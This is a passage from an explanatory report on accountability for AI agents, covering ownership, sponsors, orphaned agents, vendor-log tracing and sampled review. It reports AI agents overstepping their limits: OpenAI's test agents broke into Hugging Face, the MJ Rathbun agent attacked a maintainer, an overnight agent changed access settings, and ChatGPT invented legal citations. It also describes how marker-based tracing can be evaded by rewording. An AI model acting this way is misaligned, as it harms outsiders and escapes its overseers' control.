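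- Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015), in *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, tried again with seven projects in six programming languages and bug fixes that they had identified by hand. This time they did find a relationship, but ownership added little to what they could predict from a module's size, recent changes and number of developers.

Some of the disagreement may come from how studies measure ownership. Greiler and colleagues counted anyone with less than half of a file's changes as a minor contributor, because files have far fewer contributors than whole Windows components. Other studies count lines of code instead of changes, and *Code Ownership* (2024) suggests that such choices could explain the contradictory results.

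Even a perfect correlation would not show that naming an owner helps. Someone who has made 80% of the changes to a file knows it well, and that knowledge may be what prevents bugs. The retailer's engineer wrote none of the new import job, so in Bird's terms she would not even count as a minor contributor. Entering her name in a register would not give her a main author's knowledge. Something else could also explain the correlation. A shared library that many teams depend on is likely to have both many contributors and many chances to go wrong, whoever is responsible for it.

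Greiler and colleagues warn against simply enforcing strong ownership, partly because it keeps knowledge of the code from spreading. The Office team discouraged strong ownership, and its engineers worked on many different files while an expert in each area approved the changes. Greiler and colleagues do advise assigning an owner where nobody knows who is responsible.

### What happens when projects name owners

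GitHub's CODEOWNERS feature makes it possible to study the effect of naming owners. Projects list who is responsible for which files, and GitHub automatically asks those people to review any change to their files. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) examined about 844,000 pull requests from 222 projects and looked for sudden changes when each project adopted the feature.

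The named owners' reviewing and approving jumped at that point, and over the next year they did more of both per pull request than before. People who had written much of the code did less reviewing. Naming owners therefore changed who did the reviewing and approving, but it fell well short of guaranteeing a check, since the owners took part in only a moderate share of the pull requests that touched their files. Lulla and colleagues did not measure whether the code had fewer bugs afterwards. Part of the jump could also come from other rules that a project may introduce at the same time, such as refusing changes that no owner has approved.

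Many of the lists are also crude. Of the 645 that Lulla and colleagues could read, 244 had a single rule that assigned every file to the same owner or group. The retailer could learn from such a list whom to contact about the import job, but not who understands it.

In March 2020, the health-software company Brightsquid began making one developer accountable for each whole feature and letting that developer decide how to design it and what tasks it needed. Previously, product managers had divided features into tasks for developers to carry out. *Ownership in the Hands of Accountability at Brightsquid* (Koana, Chew and colleagues, 2023) compared four projects in the two years before and after the switch. Bugs fell from 1,248 to 267, but developers also made far fewer changes. Bugs per 100 changes, a fairer comparison, fell from about 58 to 39.

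That is encouraging, although the pandemic started in the same month, the projects were getting older and there was no comparison group. If the new arrangement did help, it was perhaps because developers gained control over the design as well as accountability. The engineer at the retailer would be accountable but would leave most of the design to the agent.

### Executives who certify accounts

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally sign a certificate for each quarterly and annual report. The certificate states that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have set up and evaluated controls to bring important information to them. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report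 can face 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that, until the Act passed, companies increasingly used accounting estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay, to make their profits look better. Afterwards they did this less, but relied more on business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Those decisions can be just as misleading, but they are harder to challenge because the accounts record them correctly. The Act also brought in a new regulator for auditors and stricter audits of internal controls, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the signatures.

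In a natural experiment that summer, before the Act passed, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no significant market reaction, but Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their chiefs certified. Investors may have learned more from a signature at banks because banks' accounts are hard for outsiders to judge. Both studies offer only limited evidence about care, since share prices reflect what investors believed, not how carefully executives had checked.

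Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to face trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy argued that they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Executives who certify only what they know can defend themselves by saying they didn't know about a fraud. The duty to evaluate controls reduces this problem, and many executives ask their subordinates to sign certificates before signing for the company themselves.

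Executives also have time to do this properly. They sign for four regular reports a year, with a large staff to help, while the retailer's engineer may have to answer for six artifacts after a single night.

### Senior managers at British banks

The UK introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in March 2016, after a financial crisis in which regulators struggled to hold individual executives responsible. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This is close to what defenders of named ownership want, because the owner knows the duty in advance and can avoid punishment by showing that they took those steps.

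The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the UK's two main financial regulators, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms have a reason to give their regulator this answer, and the survey could not compare them with similar firms outside the regime. It shows that firms took the regime seriously, but it is weak evidence that they made fewer bad decisions.

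One of the few penalties is relevant to agents because the manager had relied on somebody else's work. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million of them had trouble using their accounts. Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, had accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready. The PRA found that he had not done enough to verify this and fined him £81,620, five years after the failure. By that standard, the engineer could not rely on the agent's summary report as proof that the import job worked.

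### Ten thousand signatures a month

Personal certification can become an empty formality, as it did at American mortgage companies. In many states, a lender that wanted to foreclose on a home had to give the court a sworn statement about the debt from a person who knew the facts. After house prices collapsed, lenders needed enormous numbers of these statements, and some employees did little except sign them, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

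Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one a minute over eight-hour working days without breaks. He admitted that he had not personally checked the facts he was swearing to. At the document-processing company DocX, employees signed one another's names, so the name on a document did not show who had signed it.

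Each signature carried a serious legal risk, since a false sworn statement can be a crime. But Stephan could not have signed so many documents if he had read them properly, and most borrowers never challenged them in court. The practice came to light because lawyers for homeowners questioned him under oath. Putting his name on the statements had done nothing to make them accurate, though it did give the lawyers somebody to question.

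GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and other lenders soon halted foreclosures too. In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion over robo-signing and other abuses. Lorraine Brown, who had run DocX, went to prison for her part in producing more than a million fraudulently signed documents. The companies had decided how many documents each person would sign, and they bore most of the financial cost.

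### Lawyers and invented cases

The filing of AI-written documents in court is already a test of named ownership. In US federal courts, the lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, which is much easier than finding a subtle fault in an import job.

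The best-known example of a signature failing to make someone careful is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer, used ChatGPT for research, and it made up several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them, but had read none of them. The judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. Newspapers around the world covered the case, which should have warned other lawyers.

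Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Its cumulative total rose from about 120 cases in May 2025 to more than 500 by that November, and has grown since. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves and so don't face professional discipline.

In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines and embarrassment were not enough to deter lawyers, because there were so many cases to cite. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case before her.

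She may have been right that fines were too weak, but the count alone can't establish it. The number of new cases depends roughly on:

*new cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share the signer misses × share a court reports*

As a hypothetical example, suppose AI-assisted filings rise from 10,000 to 100,000 a year, 5% of the drafts contain a made-up case, and courts report half of those that reach them.

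| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an invented case | 500 | 5,000 |
| Share the signer misses | 20% | 5% |
| Invented cases that reach a court | 100 | 250 |
| Cases in the database | 50 | 125 |

The count more than doubles even though signers are now a quarter as likely to miss an invented case. Courts probably also report a larger share of invented cases, since judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for them. Better models could lower the count without anyone becoming more careful.

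A rising count does show that signatures and well-publicised penalties have not been enough to keep invented cases out of court. That matters to a client whose lawyer has cited one, even if such filings are rare. A court could test whether penalties make lawyers more careful by checking every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after it raised its penalties, and comparing the results with those from a court that did not raise them.

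## Does the link to an owner survive sub-agents, departures and missing registration?

The link to an owner can break when an agent creates or copies other agents, when the owner leaves, or when nobody registered the agent. An agent or artifact is orphaned if it has no known owner, or if its recorded owner has left or no longer has the power to act on it.

### Sub-agents and copies

At the retailer, the main agent created the sub-agent that opened the customer database. Suppose the retailer had registered the main agent under the engineer's name, but its platform gave each sub-agent a temporary account and deleted that account when the run ended. In the morning, the database's log would contain the name of an account that no longer existed. The security team could trace that account to the engineer only if the platform had also recorded which agent created it, or if the sub-agent had presented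 a delegation chain.

The retailer could avoid this by having all three agents share one account. The log would then lead straight to the engineer, but nobody could tell which agent had done what.

Copying settings can also leave an agent with the wrong recorded owner. A colleague might copy the settings of the engineer's agent to start another one, including the field with the engineer's name. The engineer would then be the recorded owner of an agent she had never heard of.

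### How Microsoft assigns people to agents

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID deals with some of this. Many companies use Entra to manage the logins of their staff and programs, and Agent ID extends it to AI agents. In *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*, Microsoft says that naming a sponsor, the person accountable for an agent's purpose and continued existence, is "not optional". Microsoft also describes two optional roles.

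| Role | Required? | What it involves | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Yes | Deciding whether the agent is still needed, justifying its access, and judging during a security incident whether its behaviour was expected | Can disable or delete the agent, but not change its technical settings |
| Technical owner | No | Managing the agent's settings and credentials | Can be another piece of software |
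| Manager | No | Requesting access for agents that report to them | Cannot change or delete the agent |

Microsoft calls the technical role simply "owner", but the sponsor is the one who answers for the agent.

The rules also cover agents that software creates. If a program creates an agent at a person's request, that person becomes the sponsor unless the request names somebody else. If no person is involved, the software must specify a sponsor. The retailer's sub-agents could therefore have had sponsors even though the engineer was asleep, but whoever configured the platform would have decided whom to name.

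A sponsor can also be a group, in which case every member has a sponsor's powers. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, and at most five of them can be groups. An agent sponsored by a group keeps its sponsor when one member leaves. But if the retailer made its whole 40-person data team the sponsor of the import agents, the problem of many hands would return.

Companies can create large numbers of agents from a blueprint, a template that gives them the same settings. Agents can inherit permissions from the blueprint without further approval. This makes it easy to give many agents too much access at once, but a company can quickly block every agent made from a blueprint by disabling it.

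Sponsors are responsible for agents, not for the artifacts those agents leave behind. If the retailer deleted the sub-agent after the run, the import job would still have access to the customer database, but Entra's list of sponsors would no longer help anyone find out why it had that access.

### What an inherited sponsor knows

When a sponsor leaves the company, Entra passes the role to that person's manager. Records managers would pass it to the sponsor's successor, but the post may be empty for months. The sponsor's manager is already there and has some authority over the work.

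The manager may not know about the transfer, though. Microsoft offers automated workflows that email managers and co-sponsors when a sponsor moves or leaves. Without them, according to Microsoft's guidance, the agent keeps all its permissions and "no one is alerted that the transfer occurred". Microsoft's documentation is also not fully clear about when the transfer happens. Some pages describe it as automatic, while another lists it as one of the tasks in these workflows. A company would be wise to test the transfer before relying on it.

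Even a manager who gets the email learns only that they are now responsible for the agent, not why it needs customers' orders or what would stop working without it. A sponsor who inherits an agent this way can be identified and can disable it, but may be unable to explain anything it did. Repeated departures make this worse. If the engineer sponsors 12 agents and a colleague sponsors nine, their manager inherits 21 when both leave. If the manager then leaves too, all 21 go to the head of the department, who has probably never seen any of them run.

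There seems to be no research on how much inherited sponsors know, but open-source projects offer a rough comparison. *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found that 315 had lost all their core developers. New developers took over in 128 of these (41%), mostly because they used the software themselves. The main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code. Entra gives the manager a sponsor's powers immediately, which solves the permission problem but not the lack of time. Unlike those developers, a manager who inherits an agent has not volunteered and may never have used it.

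Expiry dates could help. Entra lets companies grant access for a limited period, and Microsoft says sponsors get a notice before it ends. They can request an extension, which needs a new approval, or let the access lapse. A manager who can't find out what an agent is for could let its access lapse and wait for complaints. Many would probably request the extension instead, because they wouldn't want to be responsible for breaking the price import.

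### Oversight of thousands of agents

Alex Simons, who ran Microsoft's identity business, wrote about Agent ID in a December 2025 blog post, *Surfing the AI Wave*. He tells companies that they will have thousands or even millions of agents, "so manual oversight isn't possible". A few lines later, he says that every agent needs a human sponsor.

Both can be true if sponsors don't oversee individual agents. Suppose a company has 5,000 agents and 100 sponsors, and each sponsor spends ten minutes per agent every quarter checking that it is still needed. Each sponsor would have 50 agents and need a little over eight hours a quarter, which is manageable. With 500,000 agents and the same 100 sponsors, each sponsor would have 5,000 agents and need about 833 hours, but a quarter has only about 500 working hours. These checks would also cover only whether the agent should exist, not anything it had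 produced.

At that scale, sponsors can realistically answer only for blueprints and the automated rules that apply to them. The sponsor of a blueprint for import agents could explain why such agents are allowed to send email, but not why one of them asked a supplier to change its date format. Microsoft's rule guarantees a contact and someone who can turn the agent off, which helps after an incident, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone is paying attention beforehand.

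### How many agents have lost their owners

Much of what companies know about orphaned agents comes from vendors. Microsoft says it learned, after releasing a preview of Agent ID, that few organisations knew how many agents they had. In April 2026, it said that agents often spread without consistent sponsorship, and that inactive ones can keep their access long after anyone needs them. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells products to fix the problem and gives no figure for how many agents lack a sponsor.

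The best public data comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its users are mostly hobbyists, so it is a poor guide to how companies behave. To claim an agent there, a person has to post a message about it on Twitter, according to *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026). This links the agent to a Twitter account but doesn't establish who controls it.

*Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, which found Moltbook's database open to anyone, counted 1.5 million registered agents and only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Most of these agents were not busy; if they had been, nobody could have watched 88 of them closely. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that only about 185,000 agents, or 12% of those registered, posted or commented in the site's first eight months. Around 124,000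 were active in the busiest week, which would be about seven per owner if the 17,000 owners had owned them all. The site did not limit registrations, so a person with a simple script could create as many agents as they liked.

Wiz also found every agent's login keys in the open database. Anyone who copied a key could have posted as that agent, so even a correct ownership record didn't prove that the owner's agent had written a particular post.

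Moltbook then shut down for 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so agents could return only if their owners set them up again. This accidentally tested how many owners were still looking after their agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, estimated which agents had been running by themselves from the timing of their posts. An agent on a schedule posts at regular intervals, while one that a person prompts by hand posts irregularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, and classed the agent as autonomous if the result was below 0.5. For example, gaps that average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour give 0.25.

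Of the agents that had seemed autonomous, 75.4% did not reappear during the two-week study. Some of their owners may not have noticed the reset, and others had probably lost interest in a fad. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of agents active each week later fell to less than a tenth of its peak. So Li's figure can't be treated as the share of agents orphaned before the shutdown, but it suggests that many agents would have kept posting even though nobody cared enough to restart them. A company could use this effect deliberately by requiring sponsors to renew each agent's login every few months and letting agents stop when their logins aren't renewed.

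### An intrusion that took two investigations to trace

In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It still did not know which model was behind the intrusion, although its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to work with.

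The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing them internally and had not intended them to leave the test environment. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the two companies made the connection as follows:

- On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data.
- On July 19, a security alert at OpenAI led its staff to investigate unusual activity by its agents. They had no sign yet that this was related to Hugging Face.
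- On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and contacted Hugging Face again. It had already replaced two of these credentials because of the intrusion. The name of an OpenAI server had also turned up in its investigation.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI publicly named itself the next day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

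These agents had an owner, OpenAI, with detailed logs, a large security team and the power to stop them. But Hugging Face could not identify OpenAI from what it had seen, and for about a week after the intrusion OpenAI did not know that it was the owner Hugging Face was looking for. A list of sponsors inside OpenAI would not have helped Hugging Face. An agent identifier would have helped only if the agents had kept presenting it after leaving the environment they were supposed to stay in, which is a lot to expect.

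### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, closed a pull request from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the account seemed to belong to an autonomous agent, which responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, kept running while nobody claimed responsibility for it.

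A few days later, its operator came forward anonymously. In Shambaugh's account, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator called the agent a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it in advance, and described sending only replies of five to ten words, such as telling the agent to answer comments without asking. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

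Nobody can check most of this. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all. Someone could have asked an identifiable owner for the agent's logs, which might have settled the question.

GitHub's terms already made the person behind the account responsible, but Shambaugh could not tell from them who that was. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account soon became inactive. Somebody was evidently able to stop the agent, but they could choose when to come forward and faced no known consequences under their own name.

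### Finding an agent through its vendor's logs

Most agents depend on a model that runs on a vendor's computers, and the vendor knows which account pays for it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to use this. The victim sees what the agent does but not the account behind it, while the vendor sees the account but not what the agent does to outsiders. A marker that both can see would connect the two. The method has four steps:

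1. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker into something the agent will read. This could be a made-up reference code in a reply to its message.
2. It notes when the agent read the marker, and sends the marker and a short time window to the vendors that take part.
3. Each vendor searches its logs for sessions in that window that contain the marker.
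4. The vendor reviews any matching accounts. It can warn or suspend the customer, or pass the result to the authorised party for a legal investigation.

This might have worked on MJ Rathbun, which regularly checked GitHub for replies. GitHub's staff could have put a code in a comment and asked the vendors to look for it. The operator said the agent switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything it was doing, but the vendor whose model read the comment would still have had the code. Any long, unusual text that an agent has read can also serve as a marker. Hugging Face could perhaps have supplied such text from its own records afterwards, if the vendors had kept their logs.

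In tests by Chocron and colleagues, vendors' searches found every code that reached the model. Some codes didn't reach it because some agents shorten or summarise web pages before the model reads them. Codes in visible text reached the model more often than those in hidden parts of a page.

An operator who expects to be traced can have software reword everything before the model sees it, which destroys such codes. For this case, Chocron and colleagues use markers based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood combined with a way of talking and a topic. The authorised party secretly picks several of these properties, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain enough of them. The results below are for five planted properties.

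| Type of agent | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at the markers | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Converses with people | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Solves hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even a low false-match rate (last column) can produce many wrong matches. If 10,000 other conversations take place in the time window, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. Planting nine properties and requiring six of them cuts the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 wrong matches, but then the search finds only 79% of marked conversations. Investigators can start from such a list, but it would be a bad reason to suspend anyone's account without further evidence.

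The tests were also easier than real use in some ways. The conversations came from a model rather than real customers, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones they were compared with, which may have made them easier to detect. The false-match rate for hacking exercises is based on only 150 sessions. However, evading detection can also remove details that a scammer's agent needs. In one test, rewriting aimed at the markers removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from conversations.

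The method requires a good deal of trust in vendors, who have to search honestly, keep accurate records of which account ran which session, and not warn the customer. They also have to refuse requests from people with no right to make them, or the method could expose a critic who uses an agent to publish anonymously. Chocron and colleagues assume the vendor is honest, but in the Hugging Face case OpenAI was both the vendor and the agents' owner, so it would have been searching for evidence against itself.

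The biggest gap is agents whose operators run the model on their own computers, because no vendor has logs. This is practical for capable models. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion on its own machines with an open-weight model, which anybody can download. Open-weight models that a company hosts for its customers are still traceable. Criminals who know about tracing have a strong reason to switch to running the model themselves.

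### Registering beforehand or tracing afterwards

Registration and tracing fail in different places, so the choice between them depends on which agents one is worried about.

| | Registering beforehand | Tracing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Work for every agent, and more to keep the record current | Work for every incident, and vendors have to keep searchable logs |
| Privacy | The register links people to agents that have done nothing wrong | Vendors search bystanders' sessions and may match the wrong account |
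| Coverage | Only agents that somebody registers | Registered or not, but only if a participating vendor hosts the model |

Tracing owners only when needed takes less time overall than registering every agent if few agents ever need to be traced. As an invented example, suppose it takes five minutes to register an agent and 20 hours, or 240 times as long, to trace one. Registration then saves time only if more than one agent in 240 would otherwise have to be traced. That seems unlikely for Moltbook, where most agents never posted anything. It is much more likely for agents that can change access settings or email suppliers. The comparison leaves out the harm an agent can do during those 20 hours, which is a good reason to register dangerous agents even if doing so doesn't save time.

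Tracing helps protect privacy because it needs no new list of who runs which agent and doesn't let the authorised party read unrelated sessions. But it relies on vendors keeping detailed logs of what everyone's agents read. Pseudonymous registration can reveal less than those logs if the registry is trustworthy.

The hardest problem for registration is getting every agent registered, and stricter rules don't always help. Microsoft warns that blocking all agent identities could push teams to run agents under ordinary software accounts, which are less transparent. Tracing can reach those agents and ones like MJ Rathbun, whose operators would never have registered under their own names.

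For business agents, however, tracing usually ends at a company, as it does with an SBOM or a registry profile. All three agents from the overnight run would probably share one vendor account with every other agent in the building, and the sponsor on file might be a manager who inherited them last month.

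## Should people own each artifact, each run or the agent's limits?

A company could make people answer for each artifact, for everything that happens in one run, for an agent as a whole, or for the limits on what agents may do. For example, a manager who inherited the retailer's agents last month can switch them off but knows nothing about the email one of them sent to a supplier, which is a problem only if the manager has to answer for that email.

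### Four things a person can own

| What a person owns | What the owner must know | What adds to the work | What the owner is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each artifact | What it contains and what it will affect | Every artifact | Problems that involve several artifacts |
| Each run | The instruction, the plan and everything the run changed | Every run | Faults inside a single artifact |
| Each agent | Its purpose, its permissions and how well it has worked | Every agent | What it did on a particular night |
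| The limits | The worst that agents could do within them | Every new set of limits and every change to one | Bad work that stays within the limits |

Suppose 50 engineers at the retailer each have one main agent and start two runs a night, and each agent works under one of three sets of limits. That makes 100 runs a night and, at six artifacts per run, 600 artifacts. If better agents leave 60 artifacts per run, the number of artifacts rises to 6,000, but the numbers of runs, agents and sets of limits stay the same. Owning a run still becomes harder, because a longer run takes longer to understand, but the work probably grows much less than tenfold.

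Reviewing one artifact at a time could have caused a new problem on the night the import job slowed down. The email asked the supplier to use a new date format starting Monday, and the new import job presumably expects the new format. If a colleague rejected the new code for an unrelated fault, the old job would still be running on Monday and might be unable to read the supplier's dates. The engineer would be more likely to notice this if she were responsible for the whole run.

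She would also have a reason to ask for a plan before going home. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, so she might well have objected to something. But the second sub-agent may have decided to test against real orders only after it started work, in which case the plan would not have mentioned customer data.

An agent's owner needs more general knowledge, such as the information hospitals would have to record under a draft law on medical AI that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published on November 24, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a hospital would have to record which version of each AI tool it runs, which patients it uses the tool on, when a clinician must review or overrule the results, who hears about failures, and who answers legal complaints. The retailer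 could answer similar questions about its import agent in an afternoon, but the answers wouldn't help anyone explain the email.

Whoever owned the limits could have prevented the email and the access change, since both happened because the retailer let agents write to outsiders and change access settings. One decision could have barred every agent from doing either on any night, much as Capstone sets one retention period for a whole email account. However, limits on permissions would not prevent an import job from swapping days and months.

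### What a sample can find

Someone who owns an agent or its limits still needs to know whether the agent's work is good. Reading a random sample is the obvious way to find out without reading everything.

Suppose a share *p* of artifacts is defective, and a reviewer who looks at a defective one spots the defect with probability *d*. Each randomly chosen artifact then has a chance *pd* of leading to a discovery, and a chance 1 − *pd* of not doing so. If the checks are independent, all *n* of them find nothing with probability (1 − *pd*)^*n*. So:

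*P(finding at least one defect) = 1 − (1 − pd)^n*

If 2% of artifacts are defective and a reviewer spots half of the defects, a reviewer who checks 100 artifacts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of finding at least one defect. Raising this to 95% takes about 300 checks. The total number of artifacts hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so an owner could check 300 a month whether the agents produced 10,000 or a million.

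But finding one defect does not fix the others. Among 6,000 artifacts, 120 would be defective. A sample of 100 would contain about two of these, and the reviewer would spot about one. The other 119 would stay in use unless the discovery led someone to search for them. Sampling is therefore a good way to learn about an agent, but it gives little assurance that any particular artifact is sound.

Sampling also works badly for rare, severe errors. If one artifact in 10,000 exposes customers' data, and the reviewer again spots half of such errors, 100 checks have only a 0.5% chance of finding one. It would take about 20,000 checks to get back to 63%. The retailer would do better to check every change to an access setting and sample the rest.

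Errors that many artifacts share cause different problems. Agents built on the same model tend to repeat one another's mistakes, and a bad update can affect all of them at once. Suppose an update makes every artifact defective for one week in 50. Overall, 2% of artifacts are defective, as before, but a reviewer who takes all 100 artifacts from a single week has only a 2% chance of picking the bad week. Checking two artifacts every week gives a 75% chance of finding the fault during the bad week, though many people may already have relied on that week's work.

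The reviewer may also be unable to recognise a shared fault. Someone who doesn't know that a supplier writes the day before the month will miss a date error every time. If there is a 50% chance that the reviewer can recognise the fault, the chance of finding it in 100 checks is only 43%, and more checks can't raise it above 50%. A second reviewer with different knowledge would help more than a larger sample.

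### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing sampling on medical decisions. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its app to issue first-time acne prescriptions. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the app either chooses one of several preapproved topical treatments or declines to prescribe. It does not cover severe acne.

Physicians do less checking as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the three stages:

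1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, as well as every case that involves a side effect or that the app passes to a physician.

Accounts differ on some details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), for example, reports that the sampling is weekly.

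To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The agreement target may not be very demanding, since Nolla already reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of the app's recommendations. Meeting the safety target would also be limited evidence of safety, because even if none of 500 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or about one in 170. That evidence is probably enough for acne cream, which rarely does serious harm whoever prescribes it, but it would be weak for a heart drug.

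If the app eventually issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would be 100. If, as assumed earlier, 2% of prescriptions are defective and physicians spot half of the defects in the sample, they would have a 63% chance of finding a defective prescription in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. By then, about 60 patients would have received one.

Nolla answers for the prescriptions that nobody samples. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and bars it from using its terms of service to exclude its legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The state grants only a temporary exemption from some of its rules and does not endorse the technology. A patient with a bad reaction therefore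 knows whom to complain to, and the company can stop the treatment and may have to pay. Nolla could probably also show which answers and images led to the prescription, but no physician made the decision, so none could explain it first-hand.

Utah's draft law would not count sampling as review at all. It defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, with the authority to change or reject it. According to Nonalgorithmic, the following would not qualify:

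- checking only a sample;
- checking after the patient has received the output;
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete;
- letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it;
- review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information.

Under this definition, only Nolla's first 100 patients get meaningful review. The draft would still allow autonomous systems under temporary agreements like Nolla's, but nobody could claim that a clinician had reviewed each decision. The office plans to submit the draft to the legislature in 2027 and has asked for comments, so the wording may change.

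An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, suggests that physicians may not reduce their checks as fast as planned. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a plan for physicians to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and about 10% after that. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot. In November, a practitioner was still authorising every request, according to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026).

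Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that renewals often require individual judgement, for instance about whether a patient's condition has changed or laboratory tests are overdue. This is a serious problem for sampling, because if an error depends on one patient's circumstances, a physician learns little about it by checking other patients' renewals.

### Responsible charge in engineering

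American engineers work under a much stricter rule. When professional engineers put their seal on a drawing or report, they confirm that they were in "responsible charge" of the work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers, cites a model law that defines this as "direct control and personal supervision". The engineer must take part from conception to completion, and either make the engineering decisions or direct and control the people who make them. Licensing boards can discipline engineers for "plan stamping", which means sealing documents they reviewed once finished but had no part in designing.

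The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors applies the same principle to AI. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require engineers who use AI to keep direct control, oversee all input data, and be able to reproduce the result without any AI program. Engineers can therefore use an agent to save time, but not to do work beyond their own competence.

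The state has been more flexible about who may do the work. Until May 2024, engineers there could exercise responsible charge only over employees, according to NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*. An engineer in Utah can also seal a plan that someone else partly prepared, though that person is a licensed professional too. The engineer has to identify the part they are responsible for and review it thoroughly, under the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack.

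By these standards, the retailer's engineer could not seal the new import job, however carefully she read it in the morning. Linux and LLVM would accept a thorough review of finished code, but responsible charge would require her to direct the main design decisions while the agent was working. She could then explain the code much better, but the agent would have to wait for her at each of those decisions, so she would lose most of the benefit of running it overnight.

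That burden is reasonable for a bridge, since a mistake could kill people and the number of drawings is manageable. It is hard to justify for a price import that the retailer can easily reverse. It is easier to justify for the access setting, because one careless decision can expose thousands of customers and nobody can undo the exposure.

### Tiers, caps and expiry dates

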